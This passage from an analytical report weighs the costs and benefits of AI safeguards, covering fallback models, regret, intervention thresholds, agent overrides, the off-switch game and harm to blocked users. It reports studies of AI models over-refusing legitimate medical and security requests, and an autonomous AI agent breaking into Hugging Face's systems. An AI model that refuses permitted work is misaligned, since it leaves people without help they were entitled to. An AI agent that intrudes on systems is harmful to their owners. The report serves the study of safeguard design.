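When safeguards only block requests, their order affects which one is logged as blocking a request and how much computing the system uses. If a safeguard rewrites requests, the order also affects what users receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system.

A privacy filter might replace names and account numbers with blanks, which a fraud classifier is more likely to flag. In this example, the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of original requests but 3% of redacted ones. The pair therefore blocks 1% of harmless requests if the classifier runs before the filter, and 3% if it runs after. In the second arrangement, adding the filter to a system that already has the classifier raises the rate by two points, even though the filter never blocks anything. The Shapley shares of the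 3% are 1 point for the filter and 2 for the classifier. Running the classifier first would lower the rate by two points without weakening either safeguard's rules.

An earlier safeguard can also leave a later one with nothing to do. Chaughule and colleagues tested a variant of their system in which the wallet rule could also clear flags that had passed the gate. In eight instances the gate had already rejected every flag, so the clearing rule did nothing. It still received a Shapley value of −1/6 because, in one of the six possible orders of the judge, gate and clearing rule (judge, rule, gate), the rule comes before the gate and clears the flag itself. The rule should get no credit for causing the actual decisions, but anyone deciding whether the system needs both checks should know that either could do the job.

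Fallback creates such a chain in commercial products. Anthropic explains on its help page that Opus models have their own safeguards, so a request that a Fable classifier diverts may be blocked again. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 unit, a fallback answer 0.8 and a blocked request 0. If the classifier wrongly diverts 1,000 harmless requests, it alone loses 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 units. If the fallback model's own safeguard then blocks 100 of those requests, the total loss is 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 1 = 280 units.

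| Rule | Classifier | Fallback model's safeguard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding first | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Adding last | 280 | 80 | 360 |
| Shapley share | 240 | 40 | 280 |

This reverses the pattern for A and B. If safeguards overlap, the costs of adding each one last sum to less than the total, while safeguards that increase each other's cost make the sum exceed the total. If a company publishes both sums and the total, readers can see which effect is larger.

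### What the fallback model contributes

The fallback model also applies its own trained refusals in place of the stronger model's. Anthropic measured the effect with an automated audit, in which one model plays out scenarios that include attempts at misuse and another scores the responses. In about 720 investigations per model, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

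Mythos 5.1 also ran without the cyber classifiers in this audit, but that probably put it at a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain the result. Anthropic also points out that the fallback models are less capable of giving dangerous help, and that scores this low mostly reflect willingness to help a little. The loss of alignment may therefore add little danger. But it shows that the benefits of a classifier and a trained refusal don't simply add up, because the stronger model can't decline a request that the classifier has diverted.

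Anthropic saw a related effect when it tested how well coding agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In one test, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, almost entirely because the cyber classifier had triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8 for most requests. In another test, fallback made no difference.

For harmless requests, the same replacement can benefit users. Suppose that the stronger model would have refused 50 of the 1,000 wrongly diverted requests, and that the fallback model answers all 1,000. On those 50, the user gets an answer worth 0.8 where there would have been none, so the classifier's total cost is

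950 × (1 − 0.8) − 50 × 0.8 = 150 units

and not 200. An estimate that assumes the stronger model would have answered everything charges the classifier for losses that it didn't cause.

The quality of the fallback model matters even more. If a fallback answer is worth 0.7, then 1,000 false positives reduce performance by 300 units. If the company switches to a fallback model whose answers are worth 0.85, the same false positives reduce it by 150.

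Something like this happened to Fable 5's biology safeguards. By August 7, 2026, the fallback for blocked biology requests had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as offering "greatly improved performance for the same cost". *model drop claude opus 5*, from the newsletter handyai, reports that Opus 5 scores 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.8 on organic chemistry and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks. A chemist whose request was wrongly blocked therefore probably lost less than before, even if the classifier fired just as often.

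On the same date, Anthropic announced that it had also retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. With two improvements, the reduction credited to each again depends on the order in which they are counted. If false positives also fell by 85%, the invented answer values from above would give a drop in total cost from 300 units to 150 × 0.15 = 22.5, a reduction of 277.5.

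| Order of the changes | Saving from the better fallback | Saving from the better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model first | 150 | 127.5 |
| Classifier first | 22.5 | 255 |
| Shapley share | 86.25 | 191.25 |

The company added the fallback model before the classifier update, which makes the update look half as valuable as it would have if it had come first. Both figures are correct, but a team that wants to show how much its new classifier helped has a reason to prefer the larger one.

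Two classifiers with the same error rate can also reduce performance by different amounts if they send blocked requests to different fallback models. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a false positive probably lowers answer quality more for a programmer than for a biology student. The loss can grow when the main model improves, even if the safeguards don't change. If a new main model's answers are worth 1.1 units instead of 1, and the fallback's are still worth 0.8, the loss from each false positive grows by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 units.

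## Regret as a measure of what an override loses

So far, we have measured each loss by comparing a safeguard with its absence. A developer who finds that a safeguard loses 310 units a day also wants to know how much of that loss a better threshold or classifier would avoid. Regret measures this as the value of the best action available under a stated comparison, minus the value of the action taken. It also applies to an override in the middle of an agent's task, where the loss includes the effect on everything the agent does afterwards.

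### Hindsight and foresight

In medicine, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, define regret by comparing the outcome of a doctor's decision with the outcome of the decision that, in retrospect, would have been right. Machine-learning researchers use regret for long series of choices, which they call bandit problems after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler picks one of several machines in each round and sees only what that machine pays. After *n* rounds, the regret is

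Rₙ = maxᵢ Σ Xᵢ,ₜ − Σ X_Iₜ,ₜ

where Xᵢ,ₜ is the payout of machine *i* in round *t* and Iₜ is the machine the gambler picked. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, distinguish two ways to average this. Expected regret compares the gambler with whichever machine turned out best. Pseudo-regret uses the machine with the highest average payout, and it is never larger than expected regret.

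The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the difference between pseudo-regret and expected regret with two machines that each pay 1 unit half the time. Neither choice is a mistake, so the pseudo-regret is zero. But over 100 rounds, the luckier machine would pay about 52.8 units on average, while the gambler receives an average of 50, so the expected regret is 2.8.

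For a safeguard, the difference between regret in hindsight and regret given the available information is much larger. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, stopping a harmless request loses 0.2 units, and allowing a harmful one loses 100. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 units from stopping the request and 1 unit from allowing it, so stopping it has zero regret given the available information. In hindsight, 99 of every 100 such stops are mistakes, each with a regret of 0.2 units. Hindsight regret measures how much loss a better-informed classifier could avoid, but it is a poor reason to criticise the decision.

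### The comparison decides the answer

On the invented service, false positives lose 310 units a day, or 0.2 for each harmless request sent to the fallback, and the classifier misses 50 harmful requests. Suppose that each missed harmful request costs 100 units and that a stopped one does no damage. The daily loss is

310 + 50 × 100 = 5,310 units

The operator can also make the classifier stop more or fewer requests by moving its threshold. The other settings below are invented too.

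| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Daily loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 400 | 600 | 10,120 |
| Current | 450 | 1,550 | 5,310 |
| Wide | 480 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Widest | 490 | 12,000 | 3,400 |

Finally, suppose another classifier catches 450 harmful requests, as the current one does, but stops only 500 harmless ones. The regret of the current setting then depends on which system is the basis for comparison.

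| Compared with | Daily loss of that system | Regret of the current setting |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50,000 | −44,690 |
| Sending every request to the fallback | 19,900 | −14,590 |
| A perfect discriminator | 0 | 5,310 |
| The same classifier at its best threshold | 3,000 | 2,310 |
| The cheapest safeguard with equal recall | 5,100 | 210 |

The two negative figures mean that the current setting is better than the alternative in each case. Tsalatsanis and colleagues similarly compare medical tests with treating every patient and with treating none. The figure for no safeguard is the least certain, because attackers react to safeguards. Without the classifier, the service might receive 5,000 harmful requests a day instead of 500. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that regret becomes ambiguous when an opponent adapts to the player's choices, since different choices would have changed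 the payouts.

A perfect discriminator stops every harmful request and no harmless ones. No such system exists, so the 5,310 units are only an upper limit on what better classification could save. False positives make up only about 6% of the regret against this standard, but for the same reason they may matter more than that share suggests.

Measured against the best threshold, the regret is 2,310 units, all of it from stopping too few requests. Moving to the wide setting would raise the loss from false positives from 310 to 1,000 units. This measure of regret therefore supports a stricter safeguard even when a user complains about false positives.

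The comparison with equal recall best tests that user's complaint. Both classifiers miss 50 harmful requests, so the 100-unit estimate cancels out, and users lose 210 units for no extra protection. The rival classifier is hard to find, since a developer can only compare against designs that someone has built.

Regret totals also can't be compared between periods with different traffic. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a table of costs published with a German credit dataset. In the table, refusing a customer who would repay costs a bank 1, lending to one who would default costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose the bank accepts one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four good customers, it gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the table gives costs of 6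 and 0, a difference of 6.

Elkan calls the table erroneous, but it is a table of regrets. Each entry measures how far a decision's payoff falls short of the best available for that customer. For any one customer, the table leads to the same decision as the true payoffs, which is to refuse if the chance of default is above one in six. It fails only when someone compares totals for different groups of customers. Likewise, a safeguard's total regret can fall from one month to the next just because users sent different requests.

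### When to intervene

The best threshold follows from two losses. Let B be the loss from stopping a harmless request, H the loss from allowing a harmful one, and p the probability that the request is harmful. Stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p) · B, and allowing it has an expected loss of p · H. The safeguard should intervene when

p · H > (1 − p) · B, or p > B / (B + H)

With B = 0.2 and H = 100, the threshold is 0.2 / 100.2, or about 0.2%. Preventing one harm offsets the loss from 500 false positives. Elkan derives the general version of this formula and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

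The formula explains why the wide setting is best in the example. Moving from the current setting to the wide one stops another 30 harmful and 3,450 harmless requests, so 0.86% of the newly stopped requests are harmful, which is above the threshold. Moving from the wide setting to the widest stops only 10 more harmful requests and 7,000 more harmless ones, so the share is 0.14%, which is below it. Although 91% of interventions at the wide setting are false positives, any narrower setting in the table would do more damage overall.

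If harmful requests were more common in a classifier's training data than in real traffic, its score must be corrected before it can be used as p. Elkan gives a formula for the correction. If half the training examples were harmful but only 0.5% of real requests are, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 0.5%. To intervene at a true probability of 0.2%, the service should stop requests with scores above about 28%. This assumes that the scores were accurate on the training mix and that only the share of harmful requests has changed.

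Other fields use the same rule. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed cyberattack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. A threshold also implies how bad one error is relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If an AI company intervenes only when the probability of harm is above 5%, and a false positive loses 0.2 units, it is acting as if a missed harmful request loses 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 units, and outsiders could ask whether the company believes that.

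Sometimes a request can be reviewed instead of being blocked or allowed outright. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies defences against malicious documents that a language model retrieves, includes this third option and assigns it a fixed loss. The paper treats the ratio of H to B as a governance decision and illustrates it with values from 1 to 20. Suppose that in the example above each review loses 0.05 units and always gives the right answer. Review is better than allowing a request if p · 100 > 0.05, and better than blocking it if (1 − p) · 0.2 > 0.05. The service should therefore review every request with a probability of harm between 0.05% and 75%. Real reviewers make mistakes and take time, which would narrow the range.

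### When the harm is uncertain or has no upper limit

The 100-unit estimate of H determines most of these results. The table shows what happens on the same invented service with other values.

| Harm from a missed request, H (units) | Intervention threshold | False positives' share of regret against a perfect discriminator | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 86% | Narrow |
| 10 | 2.0% | 38% | Current |
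| 100 | 0.2% | 6% | Wide |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.6% | Widest |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.06% | Send everything to the fallback |

The current setting is the best of these only if H is between 3.8 and 23 units. Anyone who reports a single regret figure should therefore state the value of H it assumes and show at least one alternative.

If H is uncertain and the aim is to minimise expected loss, the formula should use the average value of H, not the most likely one. Suppose 90% of missed requests cause a loss of 10 units each and 10% cause a loss of 1,000 each. The average is 109 units, which gives a threshold of about 0.18%. The most likely value, 10 units, would give a threshold of 2%, more than ten times too high.

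Averages work badly for extreme harms. Suppose one missed request in a million leads to a disaster. If the disaster does a billion units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the average H. If it does 100 billion, it adds 100,000, and the service should send everything to the fallback (provided the fallback model can't cause the disaster itself). Nobody can say which of these values is right, but the choice determines whether the service should send everything to the fallback. If the average harm is infinite, the threshold drops to zero and every safeguard that might miss anything has infinite regret, so regret can't rank them.

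A company can avoid assigning a value to a catastrophe by setting the largest acceptable chance of missing a request that could lead to one. It then looks for the safeguard that loses the least value within that limit. The company still has to judge what the limit should be.

### Overrides in the middle of a task

When a safeguard stops an agent's action, the value of that single action matters less than what happens to the rest of the task. Let Q(s, a) be the expected value of the rest of the task if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues as usual. The loss from an override is

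Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, replacement)

Suppose a coding agent is about to run a command that gives the task an expected value of 0.9. An override makes it use a slower method with an expected value of 0.7, so the loss is 0.2. If the command would have damaged the database and its expected value was 0.3, the same override gains 0.4.

Stopping an agent early can lose more than stopping it late because more of the task remains. If an agent has ten files to fix, each worth 0.1, ending the task after two files loses 0.8, and ending it after eight loses 0.2. An interruption that doesn't end the task can also lose more when it comes early, if it makes later steps less reliable. Suppose the agent normally gets each step right 99% of the time, but only 97% of the time after a confusing override, and any one mistake ruins the task. With 50 steps left, the override reduces the chance of success from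 61% to 22%. With five steps left, it reduces it from 95% to 86%.

The order reverses when a task yields value only on completion. If an agent has a 60% chance of success at the start and a 95% chance just before its last step, more expected value is lost when a safeguard ends the task just before that step than when it ends the task at the start.

Regret is also harder to measure when one task has several overrides. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) points out that regret depends on the menu of options, and that it is unclear whether the menu should include options that earlier actions have ruled out. Suppose one block lowers the task's expected value from 0.9 to 0.6 and a later block lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. If each block is compared with the options still open at the time, the regrets are 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to the true loss of 0.4. Comparing the second block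 with the original 0.9 instead gives it a regret of 0.4, so adding the two figures counts the first loss twice.

### What experiments with interrupted agents found

Researchers have measured step-level losses mostly for interventions meant to help an agent succeed, not to keep it safe, but the results still show how an interruption affects a task. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents and tried four kinds of help at every step except the last. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated apps, help at a random step lowered the average score of originally successful runs by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. Some of this drop may be luck, because a run chosen for its success might fail on a second attempt even without help. Rerunning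 the same steps without help would show how much.

Li and colleagues also found that the best steps for intervening depended largely on which of the four kinds of help was given. Within a run, the correlations between the step rankings for different kinds of help were only 0.02 to 0.19. A developer therefore can't measure the loss at each step for one replacement, such as a warning, and assume the same pattern holds for another, such as handing over to a stronger model.

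Predicting failure accurately doesn't guarantee a useful override either. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. It scored failures as riskier than successes about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another's stayed at about 70%.

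They explain the difference with two rates. Let *r* be the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, *d* the share of successful runs that they ruin, and *p* the share of runs that would fail without them. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). This has the same form as the intervention threshold, with ruined runs in place of false positives and rescued runs in place of prevented harm. In a pilot test with 50 household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interventions would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and the success rate rose by 4.7 points. The estimate of *d* is shaky, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in a typical run.

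Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested whether a risk score can substitute for the difference in Q. They replayed agents to the same point in a task, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of situations and giving up was best in 48%. No threshold on the risk score can separate these cases well. When the researchers trained the controller to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure, average regret fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

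These figures compare each choice with the branch that turned out best in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues note that this inflates the absolute regret, but the inflation cancels out in the difference between two controllers that face the same branches. The improvement of 0.42 is therefore more reliable than either regret figure.

### When a safety filter loses nothing

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, an automatic override is called a safety filter. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a disaster. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained and used with the same perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best agent that never causes a disaster.

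A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The filter's possible outputs are therefore exactly the safe actions, so choosing the best filtered action is the same problem as choosing the best safe action. A learning method that finds the best solution to ordinary problems of this type will also find it with the filter in place.

The result depends on several assumptions:

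- The filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of situations from which it can stay safe forever.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning method converges, which usually requires enough exploration.

Regret also depends on which strategy the filter is compared with. If the best unrestricted strategy earns 10 units by driving through a dangerous area and the best safe one earns 7, a perfect filter has zero regret against the safe strategy and a regret of 3 against the unrestricted one. Oh and colleagues claim only zero regret against the best safe strategy. They describe their problem as the limiting case where failures carry an infinite penalty, so the 3 units are irrelevant to them.

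They tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting obstacles. One filter simulated what would happen after each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could still reach a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs on either task. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. Agents trained with either filter scored at least as well as the others. However, the standard unfiltered agent's training runs ended whenever it broke a safety rule, so its training also discouraged unsafe actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how high an agent with no safety rules could have scored.

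Today's safeguards for language-model agents meet few of these conditions. They block some safe actions, companies update them often, and the agent may not have trained with them. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an agent unaware of its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides. The theorem still helps find the cause of a loss. If a filter makes an agent perform worse than the best safe agent, then the filter blocks safe actions, the agent hasn't learned to work with it, or another assumption has failed. A developer can test the second explanation by training the agent with the filter on.

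### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

The value of a human override depends on how good the person's judgement is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether an action would. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

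Suppose the action is worth 10 with a probability of 80% and −20 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 8, because the human stops the bad cases. Now let the human make the wrong decision a share *e* of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

which is better than acting alone only if *e* is below one third. The more certain the robot is, the less human error it can tolerate. If it is 98% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to about 4%.

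| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 8.8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

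Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring loses value when the robot is fairly certain and the person's decisions depend little on the facts. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

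Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this lowers the value it produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct.

### Errors in the estimate of Q

The table above also shows how a model can misestimate the loss from an override. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that its action is good, but the true figure is 80%. The agent would estimate that asking a person who errs 10% of the time loses 0.6 units, when asking actually gains 2.8. If the model that estimates Q is equally overconfident, it will show a loss for the overrides that do the most good.

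Such shared errors are likely when the model that evaluates actions is the same as, or similar to, the model that takes them. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's errors are correlated from step to step because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. In their experiments, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

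Testers can reduce their reliance on estimates by replaying the task and trying both actions, as Li and Zhang and their colleagues did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, running the alternatives took about twice as much computing as just letting the agent continue. Doing only a quarter of the extra runs, where the estimates were least certain, kept 92% of the benefit. But testers can't replay an email sent to a real customer. Replay also can't correct a bad measure of success. If an agent finishes its task by making private files public and the test doesn't check for this, every replay will record a high value.

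A second model from a different developer, or a human expert, may notice such problems, but either could also miss them, and models trained on similar data can miss the same ones. An error that affects both actions equally cancels in the subtraction, so an evaluator that overrates every continuation by 0.1 still gets the difference right. The difference will be wrong if the evaluator overlooks a danger specific to the agent's action.

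Finally, testers can check how large an overlooked danger would have to be to change the conclusion. An override that seems to lose 0.2 units is worthwhile if the agent's action carries more than a 0.2% chance of a 100-unit harm that the estimate leaves out. To rule out a chance that large with 95% confidence, testers would need about 1,500 replays of that kind of action without a single such harm, and a measure of success that would have recorded it. Replays therefore measure the everyday value an override loses much better than the rare harm it prevents, which needs separate evidence.

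## Counting harm to the people who are blocked

Replays measure how much an intervention reduces the value of an answer or a task, but not what happens to the person who needed it. A student who can't get a chemistry problem explained and a patient who can't find out how to come off a drug may each lose one answer, so a performance score can count them equally. A harm ledger compares the harm that interventions cause with the harm they prevent, using the same unit for both. To fill it in, an analyst must find out whom the intervention blocked, what they needed, what they did instead and how much worse off they ended up.

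### Filling in the ledger

The analyst first classifies interventions by what each person was trying to do. Blocking a virologist's legitimate question counts as a harm even if the block was correct under the company's policy. If the model would have refused a request anyway, blocking it counts as neither a harm nor a benefit, because the block changes nothing.

The next step is to estimate severity, meaning how badly off each person would be if help never came. Existing scales are hard to reuse for this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical advice from AI, weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. It used these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable when nearby weights were used, which isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

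Most people blocked by a safeguard can get help elsewhere, so an estimate of harm should include only what remains after they do. Sometimes the model provides the alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 55% of refusals offered an alternative and 39% carried one out. An alternative reduces harm only if the person can use it.

Others give up, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how many. Because models choose their words partly at random, nearly identical prompts sometimes get a refusal and sometimes an answer. Kireyev used this in public chat logs to compare what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, the share of users who sent another message was clearly lower after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. But drop-off doesn't measure harm, because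 someone who stops writing may have found the answer with a search engine, and someone who writes again may only be retrying the refused request. Traffic logs also don't show what happens to users who leave the service.

Finally, the analyst adds harm from delay, when a substitute comes too late to be fully useful, and harm to third parties, such as the customers of a company whose security engineer couldn't get help.

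Suppose each of the 1,550 daily false positives on the invented service comes from a different person, and one unit is still the value of a full answer to an average request. The other numbers in the table are also invented.

| What the person needed | People | Left without adequate help | Harm to each of those (units) | Total (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or homework | 1,400 | 140 | 0.1 | 14 |
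| Ordinary work | 140 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Urgent help with health or security | 10 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The other eight people with urgent problems found help late and lost 5 units each, which adds 40. The two who found none also exposed other people to 20 units of harm each, which adds another 40. The total is 222 units, less than the 310 units calculated from a flat loss of 0.2 units per false positive. But the ten urgent cases account for 180 of the 222 units, and with 20 such cases and the same mix of outcomes, the total would be 402. Urgent cases are also easy to miss, because a random sample of 300 false positives drawn over several months would have about a one-in-seven chance of containing none.

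### The break-even point

A company without any severity estimates can still calculate how harmful the stopped requests would have to be for the safeguard to be worthwhile:

break-even harm = harm caused by interventions / harmful requests stopped

With the flat loss, the break-even point is 310 / 450, or about 0.69 units. If the average harmful request would have done more damage than that, the classifier prevents more harm than it causes. Using the ledger total of 222 units instead lowers the break-even point to 0.49 units.

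Both figures assume that the fallback prevents the whole harm. If the weaker model still gives half of the dangerous help, the 0.69 doubles to 1.38. Outright refusal prevents all of it but loses 1,550 units, so its break-even point is 3.44. A company that already uses fallback needs a different comparison, because switching to refusal would lose another 1,240 units and prevent only the remaining half of the harm. That is worthwhile if the average harmful request does more than

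1,240 / (450 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5 units

of damage.

The denominator should include only requests that were actually harmful. If an operator's policy counts the 400 legitimate dual-use requests as correct stops, the operator could divide a loss of 230 units by 850 stops and report a break-even point of 0.27, even though the outcomes are the same for everyone.

### Help withheld in medicine

Medicine is a good field for studying harm from missing answers because doctors can judge what a patient needed. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark by adapting 100 cases in which a general physician had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers then checked which actions each AI system recommended.

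Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found that this inaction could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases.

These omissions should not be counted as harm caused by a safeguard. A model can leave out a blood test because it failed to identify the need for one, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The study does provide a comparison for the substitutes step. If a refusal led to no care at all, the potential for severe harm would rise by between 12 and 34 percentage points, depending on the system. But doctors without AI still treat their patients. In a randomized experiment with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access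 to AI improved treatment plans only modestly over conventional resources, partly because the physicians left out many of its good suggestions. The harm from withholding AI from a doctor is therefore probably much smaller than the comparison with no care suggests. For a patient with no doctor to ask, the harm may be closer to that estimate.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested more directly whether caution causes omissions. It has 60 scenarios in which safety training seems to discourage good medical advice, and 44 of them form pairs that present the same problem once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one pair, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days of an anxiety drug left and a six-week wait to see a new psychiatrist. Stopping such a drug suddenly can cause seizures. In all five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose,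 but it gave one to a psychiatrist in all five.

The models clearly knew some of what they withheld from patients. On the actions most likely to conflict with safety training, five models gave patients 68.9% of what the checklist required and doctors 82.0%. On the other actions, they gave patients 71.2% and doctors 72.9%. This pattern is the best evidence in the study that caution rather than ignorance caused the gap. It isn't conclusive, because the two versions of a scenario also differed in wording and clinical detail, and models that Gringras had ranked as more heavily safety-trained didn't show larger gaps.

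How much harm the omissions did is much less clear. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found at least some omission harm in 551 of 767 responses. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 477 of those 551 as harmless. Two physicians who used the second model's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so one bad judge doesn't fully explain the models' disagreement. Those rules cap the harm score whenever an answer gives the user one workable path, such as going to an emergency department. All the refusals in the anxiety-drug case offered such a path and warned against stopping the drug suddenly. Whether they were harmful depends on whether the patient could get a prescription that way and whether the withheld schedule was safe. Gringras notes that no guideline validates the ten-day schedule in the benchmark's reference answer.

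### Blocked defenders

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, because they have to ask about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the user's authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't.

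These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a full and helpful analysis of a suspicious file. In a check of 200 answers, the phrase list labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled only 35%. The paper also reports no effect of refusals on the teams' scores, so it does not show that the refusals left anyone worse off.

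Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case in which a blocked user found a substitute. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, which host AI models and datasets, and the company wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face doesn't report how long the switch took, and it says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

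Cisco Talos later wrote that the switch delayed the response, a claim that Hugging Face's account doesn't include. Talos calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and recommends that organizations have models whose restrictions they control. Talos is the research arm of a company that sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its advice to measure refusal rates is sensible.

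techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a similar experience on a smaller scale. Claude Code found a security flaw in a developer's own product, and a safeguard then stopped the work. He objected to applying for an exemption, which meant sending identification and waiting several business days, so he used an open model to confirm and fix the flaw. This is one angry anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such blocks happen. It would count as some lost time and no lasting security harm, since the open model worked. A developer who didn't know about open models might have left the flaw in place, putting users at risk.

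### Estimating the harm prevented

The other side of the ledger is harder to fill in, because it consists of events that didn't happen. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract, and scale the result according to how freely people can use the model. With their central values, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview must have its effective exposure cut to about 1.5% of that of an openly sold service to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion a year with open sale. The figure is only an illustration. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves,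 and the result scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

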